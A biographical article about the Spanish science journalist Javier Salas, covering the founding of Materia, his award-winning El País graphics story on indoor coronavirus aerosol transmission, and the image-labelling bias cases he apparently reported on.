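# Javier Salas: science journalist, co-founder of Materia and editor at El País

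## Early newspaper work and the founding of Materia, to 2014

Javier Salas is a Spanish journalist and deputy editor for science, health and technology at El País, the Madrid daily. Readers outside Spain know him mainly for a story about how the coronavirus spreads through indoor air, which won him and his colleague Mariano Zafra an American science journalism award in 2021. He also writes about algorithms and artificial intelligence. He helped start the newspaper Público in 2007 and the science news site Materia in 2012, and came to El País through Materia.

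Little about his life before Materia is public. The fullest source is *Javier Salas*, a short biography on CASW Showcase, where the US Council for the Advancement of Science Writing presents prizewinning journalism. It says that he had worked in mainstream media for more than fifteen years, was on Público's founding team, worked at the website of Informativos Telecinco (the news service of a private television channel) and was at El País from 2014. It doesn't mention a degree or university, or give dates for his work at Público and Telecinco.

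The order of these jobs is also uncertain. Público comes before Telecinco in the biography, but the sentence reads as a list, not a sequence. Materia's newsroom in 2012 consisted of people from Público's science section, so if Salas stayed at Público from its first issue to its last, the Telecinco job probably came before 2007. He could also have left for Telecinco and come back, or worked there in the few months between Público's closure and Materia's launch.

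### The science pages of Público

Público appeared in print from 2007 to 2012. Its science editor was Patricia Fernández de Lis, who had already covered technology and the internet for more than ten years at El País. According to her speaker's biography for a 2015 conference (*Patricia Fernández de Lis*, from the IAC, the astrophysics institute of the Canary Islands), seven journalists filled three or four science pages every day, which made the section one of the largest in the European press. Fernández de Lis herself gave higher figures, citing four to six pages in a 2013 interview with the Valencian science magazine Mètode and six when she talked to the science writer Jesús Méndez (2018), in *Nuevos modelos de periodismo científico*.

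Fernández de Lis told Mètode that two science articles were always among the ten most visited on Público's website. She said that on the day Spain won the football World Cup, football stories filled the top ten on every other site, but an article about a European Space Agency mission came seventh on Público's. She was recalling her own section as its editor and gave no traffic data. In 2010 the jury of the Casa de las Ciencias, a science museum in A Coruña, gave Público its special Prisma prize for science popularisation.

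The newspaper still closed its print edition in February 2012, and about 126 people lost their jobs, according to Maite Fernandez (2018) in *How a Spanish website fills a void in science and tech news*, an article for the journalists' network IJNet. The article's text dates from February 2013, despite the later year on the page. Spain was in a deep recession, and newspapers everywhere were losing income. Méndez writes that science desks were among the first affected and among the hardest hit. Fernández de Lis told Mètode that this happened because, in a crisis, editors defend the subjects on which they compete with one another, such as politics, the economy and sport, and give up the ones that set them apart, which she called "a bit absurd".

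### Seven journalists and a website

After the closure, readers wrote to the science team by email and on social networks. Some were friends and relatives, but many were strangers, and a good number asked that science not disappear from the news. Fernández de Lis says these messages persuaded her and her colleagues to carry on by themselves. They expected no other outlet to give science as much space as Público had. They also saw that there were plenty of science blogs in Spanish but not much science news online.

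Materia went live on 3 July 2012. The IAC biography gives 3 June, but an announcement published on the day of the launch by the Spanish sceptics' website escepticos.es gives July, and is better evidence. Salas founded Materia with Fernández de Lis and five other colleagues: Daniel Mediavilla, Nuño Domínguez, Manuel Ansede, Francisco Doménech and Miguel Ángel Criado. The list comes from Fundación BBVA's *Premios y Ayudas CSIC*, the booklet for a science communication prize that the seven later shared. Fernández de Lis was the director. Doménech built the website, and the company Materia Publicaciones Científicas published it from the Calle del Noviciado in Madrid.

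The team required every piece on the site to be specialised, well made, thoroughly sourced and understandable to non-specialists. According to a sort of manifesto, Materia would not be a "container" for freelance stories with no editorial structure behind them, or a catalogue of gadgets and product launches. Fernández de Lis objected in particular to advertising that passes for innovation news, such as stories about the launch of a new version of a phone. She also insisted on a physical newsroom, which most science blogs did without, because she thought people choose and edit stories better when they talk about them all day.

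An editorial council of outside figures supported the journalists. Its members included the philosopher Mario Bunge, the palaeoanthropologist José María Bermúdez de Castro and the malaria researcher Pedro Alonso.

In its first year Materia published around 750 stories and 90 videos, according to *Encuentros Materia III*, an announcement on the sceptics' site escepticos.es. Seven people produced about two stories a day, and some of them also had a website and a company to run. The most covered and debated subject was how Spain could keep investing in research while money was short. Materia organised a public debate on it, "Salvemos la Ciencia" (Let's save science), for 19 September 2013 at the CaixaForum in Madrid.

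Salas's share of those 750 stories is hard to establish. One example of his work from this period is *La pseudociencia se cuela en el Congreso* (Salas, 2013), an article about pseudoscience in the Spanish parliament that the news site La Marea published on 27 September 2013. In the space of two days, the official bulletin of the lower house had recorded two claims presented as scientific. One deputy defended the effectiveness of homeopathy. Another, from a different party group, cited a scientific study to argue that bulls do not suffer in the bullring, but Salas reported that no such study exists. The article also mentioned a minister, José Manuel Soria, who had said that the Greenwich meridian passes through the Canary Islands, when it crosses the east of mainland Spain, well over a thousand kilometres away. Salas accepted that deputies sometimes say inaccurate or even untrue things in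 the chamber, but he objected to their presenting these claims as science.

La Marea may have reprinted the piece from Materia, since Salas was working there at the time and Materia let anyone reprint its stories, or he may have written it for La Marea directly. The usual science story explains a finding published in a journal, but here Salas started from a political document and checked what it contained.

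### Free to reprint, hard to fund

Republication was part of Materia's plan from the beginning. The Communication Initiative's *Materia, La Web de Noticias de Ciencia* (September 2012) describes the site as an editing experiment, with material meant for reuse in Spain, Latin America and the United States. Materia published under a Creative Commons licence that let other outlets reproduce whole articles free of charge as long as they credited the source. By February 2013 more than 200 publications had done so, including El Comercio in Peru, El Observador in Uruguay and 20 Minutos in Spain.

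Fernández de Lis gave two reasons for giving the work away. First, she held that investment in science is what separates prosperous societies from those still becoming prosperous, and that spreading scientific information is part of that investment. Second, she thought it helped Materia commercially, though indirectly. She conceded to Fernandez that reprints brought in no immediate money, but said that each one introduced Materia to new readers and that the links back to the site raised its ranking in Google's results.

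At that point Materia had 185,000 unique users a month, 70 percent of them in Spain and the rest in Latin America. The site had received a little over 1.5 million page views in its first seven months. If the monthly figure was typical of the whole period, the average visitor opened barely more than one page a month, as one would expect of people arriving from a search engine or a shared link. Such traffic doesn't bring in much advertising. These figures exclude people who read Materia's stories in other newspapers, and there may have been far more of them. The site's Twitter following grew from about 43,000 in early 2013 to 87,700 in August 2014.

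The team planned to fund Materia through advertising, special content for tablets and phones, conferences, and donations from readers. It would refuse advertisements for horoscopes and fad diets, advertisements from polluting companies, and anything else it considered offensive. On 13 August 2014, weeks before the move to El País, the site's home page had advertising, a donation button and an appeal to readers to become patrons of the project (Materia, 2014).

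The same page had links to OpenMind, a website of the Spanish bank BBVA with articles on science, technology and society. One block carried the words "en colaboración con" (in collaboration with) and a link to the bank's site. Two short items elsewhere on the page, about the overheads of aid organisations and the guitar maker Leo Fender, also led to OpenMind. An undated author page on the bank's site, OpenMind's *Santiago Graiño Knobel*, is labelled "Created by Materia for OpenMind", so Materia was also producing content for BBVA. That looks like a paid commission, which for a newsroom of seven could easily have been worth more than readers' donations. Neither side has published a figure, so OpenMind's share of Materia's income remains unknown.

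### Into El País

Materia reached an agreement with El País in September 2014 and became the newspaper's science section the following month. Fernández de Lis returned to El País, her former employer, as editor in chief of science and technology. Salas also moved to the newspaper and has since worked in both its science and technology sections.

The Materia name survived, and in April 2016 El País (2016) still described Materia as the newspaper's science website, in a notice for a series of popular science books whose contents Materia had coordinated. The team also stayed largely together, although Méndez counted six journalists in 2018, compared with seven founders. The team joined El País's existing science writers, and Fernández de Lis described a merger of two editorial teams in the IAC's 2015 interview, *The Severo Ochoa award has given an impulse to excellence in science*. El País contributed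 reporters and popularisers with established reputations, and Materia contributed what she called the most important science website in Spanish, with the largest readership and social media following. The joint section ran daily news and regular features, including one on discoveries by Spanish and Latin American researchers, a series of stories about space that the IAC coordinated, and a page of logic puzzles.

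Science coverage at El País grew substantially between 2012 and 2014. Science had been a subsection of the newspaper's society pages until October 2014. López-Pérez and Olvera-Lobo (2015), in *Tratamiento de la información científica en las ediciones digitales de los periódicos*, counted the science stories in the online editions of four Spanish newspapers each December. El País had 33 in 2012, 43 in 2013 and 75 in 2014. From 2013 to 2014, El Mundo and ABC added only five stories each, while the free newspaper 20 Minutos, which also opened a science section in 2014, went from 49 to 103. Stories about Spanish research in El País rose from 10 to 24.

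López-Pérez and Olvera-Lobo suggest that the new section may account for the rise. They are right to be cautious, because one month a year is a small sample and coverage at El País was already growing before the Materia team arrived. Still, the timing and the comparison with El Mundo and ABC make the new section the most likely explanation. The share of stories that relied on a high-impact journal such as *Nature* or *Science* rose from about a third to 45 percent, so the larger section also relied more on the journals' choice of what counts as news.

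The founders mostly gained time. Fernández de Lis told Méndez that her daily work had not changed much, but the team published far more because nobody had to spend hours working out how to survive. She said the journalism had been the easy part of running Materia, since they already knew how to do it, and the paperwork and the search for funding had been the hardest.

She said of carrying on independently, "No sé si hubiéramos sobrevivido" ("I don't know if we would have survived"). But she also described the site as sustainable, if precariously so, and said other media had made offers. The move therefore looks more like a choice among offers than a rescue, though the team had kept the newsroom going for two years and did not know how much longer it could continue.

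## Reporter and editor at El País: the coronavirus story and the awards

Salas later became deputy editor at El País, but the date of that promotion isn't public. The title appears in his undated biography on CASW Showcase, though the heading omits "deputy". Mariano Zafra, the graphics journalist who made the coronavirus story with Salas, was head of graphics at El País until 2023, according to his own page on the site. Both pages accompany the same story, so Salas's biography probably also dates from 2023 or later.

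A press release weakly suggests that Salas was promoted to editor after mid-2021. In June 2021, the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC, 2021) announced a prize for Materia's founders, listing Patricia Fernández de Lis as editor in chief and Salas without a title. But the other five founders had no titles either, so he may already have been an editor by then. It is also unconfirmed whether he still held the post in late 2026.

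### Droplets or aerosols

The story that made him known abroad appeared on 29 October 2020, when Europe was in its second wave and had no vaccine. Scientists still disagreed about how people caught the virus. Early in the pandemic, health authorities had thought that the main route was large droplets from coughs and sneezes, which land in the eyes, nose or mouth of somebody close by. These droplets fall to the ground within seconds, so keeping two metres apart should be enough to avoid them.

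Other scientists argued that much of the infection came from aerosols, particles small enough to float. An infected person releases them by breathing and talking. Indoors they behave rather like cigarette smoke, spreading beyond two metres and building up unless someone opens a window. If this is right, people need fresh air and shorter visits as well as distance and clean hands.

By October, recent publications had forced the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to acknowledge aerosol transmission, Zafra and Salas reported in *A room, a bar and a classroom*. The CDC accepted that people had caught the virus from more than two metres away in badly ventilated rooms. An article in *Science* went further and found "overwhelming evidence" that the airborne route was a major one. But National Geographic's *Spanish Flu* described aerosol researchers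 as "still squaring off" with traditionalists who regarded large droplets as the most worrying route.

Zafra and Salas sided with the aerosol researchers. They told readers that the virus spreads through the air, especially indoors, and devoted the story to what people could do about it.

### Three rooms

The story is a sequence of three-dimensional drawings. Each scene starts with a group of people in a closed room, one of them infected and marked in red as "patient 0". The drawings show how many others catch the virus if nobody takes precautions, if everybody wears a mask, and if the group also ventilates the room and leaves sooner. The people and the room stay the same, so readers can see the effect of the precautions.

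| Scene | Nobody takes precautions | Masks only | Masks, ventilation and less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room, 6 people | 5 infected after 4 hours | 4 | Fewer than 1, after 2 hours |
| Bar, 15 customers and 3 staff | 14 infected after 4 hours | 8 | 1, after 2 hours |
| Classroom, teacher and 24 pupils | Up to 12 infected after 2 hours | 5 | A dramatic drop, with no figure, after 1 hour |

"Fewer than 1" is an average. If many such groups met under the same conditions, some would have a new case and most would have none.

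The choice of these places was based on Spanish outbreak records. About 31 percent of recorded outbreaks came from gatherings at home, mainly of family and friends. Outbreaks in nightclubs were much larger, with 27 infections on average against six at family gatherings, and one night at a club in Córdoba led to 73 positive tests. Schools accounted for only 6 percent of outbreaks, but they showed how much transmission depends on who is infected, since a teacher talks in a raised voice for most of the lesson while a pupil speaks now and then. According to the story, talking releases ten times as many particles as staying silent, and shouting fifty times as many.

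### The calculation behind the classroom

The numbers come from the Covid Airborne Transmission Estimator, a tool developed by a group under José Luis Jiménez, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Colorado. It joins two methods that researchers had used for decades, one for tracking pollutants indoors and one for the risk of infectious disease. The first estimates how much virus is in the air, given how much the infected person breathes out, how big the room is and how fast fresh air replaces the old. Together with the length of the visit, this gives the average number of infectious doses, n, that each other person inhales. The second method turns n into a probability of infection:

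P = 1 − e⁻ⁿ

Someone who inhales one dose on average has a 63 percent chance of infection. Two doses raise the chance to 86 percent. The second dose adds less because many people who inhale it would have caught the virus from the first.

In the classroom scenario, the teacher is infected, the windows are shut and nobody wears a mask. After two hours, up to 12 of the 24 pupils could have the virus. That is a probability of one half, which corresponds to about 0.69 doses per pupil. With masks, the number falls to five pupils, or about 0.23 doses each, so masks remove roughly two thirds of the dose in this scenario. The teacher's mask holds back some of the virus, and each pupil's mask filters some of the rest.

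Zafra and Salas write only that the risk "drops dramatically" in the last step, in which the class airs the room and stops after an hour. The equation gives a rough estimate for the shorter lesson alone. Virus accumulates in a closed room, so the second hour is more dangerous than the first, and halving the lesson cuts the dose by between half and three quarters. With masks on, that would leave between one and three infected pupils, even without airing the room.

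The same arithmetic explains why masks seem to achieve so little in the living room, where they reduce infections only from five to four. Four hours of loud talk in a small closed space might give each guest four doses and a 98 percent chance of infection. If masks remove two thirds of that dose, the chance is still about 74 percent. Masks remove the same share of the dose there as in the classroom, but the starting dose is far too high for masks alone to prevent most infections.

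### What the estimate assumes

The story's methodology note explains the limits of the calculation, which assumes that nobody is immune and that everyone stays two metres apart, so the result excludes infection by droplets. People who sit closer together would run a higher risk than the drawings show. The calculation also assumes a loud voice and an average mask, between surgical and cloth. The least certain number is the amount of virus that one infected person gives off, which scientists could not measure well and which varies greatly between people.

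Real outbreaks helped to fill that gap. The most important was a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020, attended by 61 of the choir's 120 members. They tried to keep their distance and follow hygiene measures, but sang for two and a half hours without masks or ventilation. According to the story, one singer infected 53 others, two of whom died. Some of those infected had been 14 metres away, which is hard to explain by droplets. Scientists later calculated that masks would have cut the share infected from 87 percent to about 44 percent, and that a shorter rehearsal in a better-ventilated room would have produced only two cases. One caption on the choir drawing overstates the outbreak by saying that the singer infected "everybody else", when the text gives 53 of 61.

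The choir outbreak is good evidence that aerosols can infect people throughout a room, but it is not a reliable indication of how much virus the average patient emits. Researchers analyse an outbreak in detail because many people fell ill, so the emission rates they derive are likely to be higher than average.

A study from Spain covered 282 clusters of cases in March and April 2020. According to a summary by the University of Washington, 12 percent of contacts became infected when the first patient had little virus in the body, and 24 percent when the patient had a lot. Even the higher figure is far below the five out of five in the living room. The two results are compatible, because few of those contacts can have spent four hours shouting in a sealed room with the patient. But a reader could easily conclude that one infected guest normally infects the whole party, and some of Zafra and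 Salas's wording encourages this. They write that pupils "could" become infected, but that the guests and the bar's customers "will" be.

Another objection is that models of this kind usually treat the virus as evenly mixed through the room. In The Conversation's *When COVID-19 superspreaders are talking, where you sit in the room matters*, a researcher describes a test of that assumption in a university classroom for 30 students whose ventilation met the recommended standards. The team released particles about the size of those people exhale and tracked them with sensors. Good ventilation lowered the risk in larger rooms, but probably not equally for every seat.

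The assumption that air is well mixed is doubtful only for the ventilated classroom in the El País story, which gives no number for that scene. The same researcher accepts that the assumption probably holds in small or badly ventilated rooms, which covers the living room and all the scenes with closed windows. Zafra and Salas also pointed out that in real outbreaks in unventilated classrooms, pupils had caught the virus wherever they sat.

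Both objections apply to the method in general, and neither author was responding to El País. Zafra and Salas had already written that their calculation was not exhaustive and served to show how people could lower the risk by changing conditions under their control. Jiménez likewise told National Geographic that the model was valuable for comparing relative risks. It holds up well for that purpose. If the true emission rate were half the assumed one, every scene would have fewer infections, but masks, fresh air and shorter visits would still help and work best together.

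El País (2021) later reported on its front page of 12 September that an unvaccinated teacher in California had kept teaching with symptoms, and that half of the 24 pupils tested positive within a week. The drawing in the coronavirus story also showed 12 out of 24, but the match proves little because the drawing covers two hours and the Californian cases emerged over several days.

### Nineteen million readers

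The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) says the coronavirus story had more than 12 million readers in Spanish and seven million in English. In June 2021, CSIC also gave a figure of 12 million and called the story the most read in the history of El País. It was translated into many languages, including Chinese.

Other outlets covered it within days. On 31 October the US technology site BGR listed the results scene by scene in *Scary Videos Show How Easily Coronavirus Spreads Indoors* (2020). BGR reported the numbers accurately but dropped some of the caution. Zafra and Salas had written that up to 12 pupils could become infected, but BGR wrote that 12 students "get infected". The Association of Health Care Journalists, a professional body for medical reporters, also recommended the graphics in *Transmission data*.

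Much of this success must be due to the drawings, and Zafra had experience in that kind of work. According to his personal website, *Mariano Zafra*, he became head of the graphics and storytelling team at El País in October 2019, after four years at The Wall Street Journal. Luis Almodóvar made the videos and Heather Galloway the English version. Zafra and Salas shared the byline, and neither has published an account of who did what. Given their jobs, Salas probably did most of the scientific reporting and Zafra most of the visual design.

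### Who won what

Salas's four main awards date from 2021, and he shared them all. He and Zafra won three for the coronavirus story, and the seven founders of Materia won the fourth for their work since 2012.

The award best known abroad is the AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Award, for science reporting aimed at the general public. Zafra and Salas won the Gold Award for science reporting by a large outlet. The Kavli Foundation counted entries from 47 countries (*Celebrating Science Journalists Around the World*, 2021). That year's Gold Award in the magazine category also went to an article about airborne infection, Megan Molteni's "The 60-Year-Old Scientific Screwup That Helped Covid Kill" in Wired.

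The AAAS describes Zafra and Salas as the first winners from a Spanish news outlet. CASW Showcase goes further and calls them the first Spanish journalists to win. The AAAS wording is safer because it would still be true if a Spaniard had won earlier while working for a foreign outlet.

Salas and Zafra won the Ortega y Gasset Award for best multimedia coverage for this one story. CASW Showcase states that Salas received it "in recognition of his accomplishments", which could suggest a career prize, but that year's career award went to the Nicaraguan journalist Carlos Fernando Chamorro. According to Primicias' *Isabela Ponce gana uno de los Premios Ortega y Gasset de Periodismo*, the jury met on 25 May and valued journalism's role as a public service during the pandemic. Each prize was worth 15,000 euros and came with a work by the sculptor Eduardo Chillida.

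El País created the Ortega y Gasset awards in 1984, and the jury met at the newspaper's headquarters, so the paper's prize went to its own staff. The competition is open to work published in Spanish anywhere in the world, and the other three winners in 2021 came from elsewhere. Still, the Kavli award is better evidence of how outsiders judged the story, as is the "Best of Show" that Zafra and Salas also won at the Malofiej awards, an international competition for news graphics.

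The Materia team won the journalists' category of the first CSIC and BBVA Foundation award for science communication, a prize worth 40,000 euros. The organisers received 114 entries across this category and a parallel one for researchers, which went to five scientists who had explained the pandemic to the public. The jury called Materia the world reference for science communication in Spanish. It praised the founders for combining solid sources with accessible language, and for covering the weaknesses of research as well as its discoveries.

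CSIC cited the coronavirus story as an example of Materia's new formats, alongside an early interview with the RNA vaccine pioneer Katalin Karikó. But the prize honoured about a decade of work by all seven founders, and Zafra, who was not a founder, did not share in the prize. The sponsors already knew Materia. CSIC runs many of the laboratories that a Spanish science desk reports on, and Materia had produced content for the BBVA bank's OpenMind site.

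## How artificial intelligence entered his reporting

It is unclear when AI became one of Salas's regular subjects at El País, and his biography on CASW Showcase names no article about it. The most likely early examples are two El País pieces about algorithmic bias, systematic errors that lead an automated system to treat some groups of people worse than others. "Si está en la cocina, es una mujer" (roughly, "If it's in the kitchen, it's a woman") dates from about 2017. The other, from about January 2018, is about Google removing gorillas from its photo labels. Both are probably by Salas, but his byline and the exact dates are unconfirmed, so they are only weak evidence of his interests and can't be used to infer his opinions.

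AI was already a common subject in the Spanish press by then. Tajahuerce-Ángel and Franco, of the Complutense University of Madrid, collected 384 articles on robotics and AI from the online editions of El País, El Mundo and La Vanguardia between January 2017 and March 2018 to study whether the coverage repeated sexist stereotypes. Their sample alone averages about 26 articles a month, so two pieces on bias would have been a very small part of the coverage.

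### Women in the kitchen

The kitchen example comes from Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They studied a system that describes photographs by filling in a form: what activity is going on, who is doing it, with what tool and where. The system learns from thousands of photographs that people have already labelled. Zhao and colleagues measured gender bias for each activity as a simple share, which for cooking is

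b = (cooking photos showing a woman) / (cooking photos showing a woman or a man)

Women made up 67% of the cooks in the training photographs. When the trained system labelled new photographs, it identified 84% of the cooks as women, but some of these were men standing at a stove.

The paper's abstract gives the same result as a disparity that grows from 33 percent to 68 percent. Those figures are the gaps, in percentage points, between women's and men's shares of the people cooking. The training photographs had two women cooking for every man, and the system's labels had about five.

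A system trained to copy its examples can end up more lopsided than they are because training rewards correct answers, even when the overall proportions are wrong. Suppose 67 percent of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, and the system can tell a man from a woman in only half of the pictures. In the other half, its best guess is always "woman", which is right about two times out of three. It then labels 0.5 × 67 + 50, or about 84 percent, of the cooks as women. The real system is more complicated, but this shows how a modest imbalance in the data can become a large one in the output without anyone intending it.

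Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing how the system chose its labels, without retraining it. They had it label a whole collection of photographs together while keeping the share of women in each activity close to that in the training data. Men's share of the cooks rose from 16 to 20 percent, still well below the 33 percent in the training photographs. Across all activities, the method removed about 40 percent of the exaggeration with almost no loss of accuracy. Even a perfect version would have kept the training photographs' two-to-one ratio of women to men among cooks.

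The obvious alternative is to balance the training photographs so that each pairing of gender and activity appears equally often. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Tianlu Wang and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, found that systems trained this way still exaggerated the link between gender and activity. Photographs contain many unlabelled clues, such as other objects in the scene, and a system can pick up gender from those. The problem reappeared in image generators. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported that a widely used one portrayed some occupations with a stronger gender or racial imbalance than US employment figures show.

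### Google's missing gorillas

The Google case involved the company's Photos app, launched in May 2015, which recognised what was in a picture and sorted albums by label. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, found that the app had made a folder called "Gorillas" containing only pictures of him and a friend, according to Eticas Foundation's *Google Photos’ racist labeling*. Alciné complained on Twitter and asked what sample images Google had used to get such a result. His question was about the training data, as in the kitchen case.

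Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Yonatan Zunger, then its chief social architect, conceded that the software needed much more work and added that it had labelled people of all races as dogs, as ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* reported on 2 July. That may well be true, but comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult, so the two errors aren't equivalent, even if both count equally as wrong labels.

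ANSA wrote that Google had removed the gorilla label "for the time being". In January 2018 the US magazine Wired tested the app with more than 40,000 pictures, many of them of animals. The app found pandas and poodles without trouble but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked the terms. The block was still in place in May 2023, when PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* reported that the app could not find the animals.

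Blocking a label hides one particular mistake without making the software any better at telling faces apart, and it also stops the app from labelling real pictures of gorillas. The commercial reason is easy to understand. If the software put the label on just one picture of a person in ten million, a service holding a billion such pictures would still produce a hundred cases like Alciné's. Google could greatly improve the system and still be unable to promise that the mistake would never happen again, whereas deleting the label rules it out at once. The block is therefore weak evidence of how good the recognition software had become by 2023, but it does show that Google still preferred a missing feature to a small risk of repeating the insult.

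The kitchen bias was also harder to notice. Alciné could see what was wrong from one folder, but a single man labelled as a woman looks like an ordinary error, and the pattern appears only when somebody counts the labels across a large collection.

### Platforms, chatbots and his own views

There is no confirmed list of articles Salas wrote after 2018 on recommendation systems, social platforms or language models, the technology behind chatbots. El País has published many articles on these subjects, but they are the work of the whole newsroom. SMC Spain, an office that collects scientists' reactions to new research for journalists, describes him in an undated testimonial as head of the newspaper's section for science, health and wellness, and technology. An editor in that job may work on many AI stories without writing any of them, so guessing which ones he wrote is especially risky.

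In the same testimonial, Salas says he reads all of the office's emails in full, partly so as not to miss anything important. He uses the expert comments to judge quickly how much a study matters, to find out whether specialists agree about it, and to find people he might interview for later stories. He is talking about research in general and doesn't mention AI.

There is no confirmed public statement by Salas on severe risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it.
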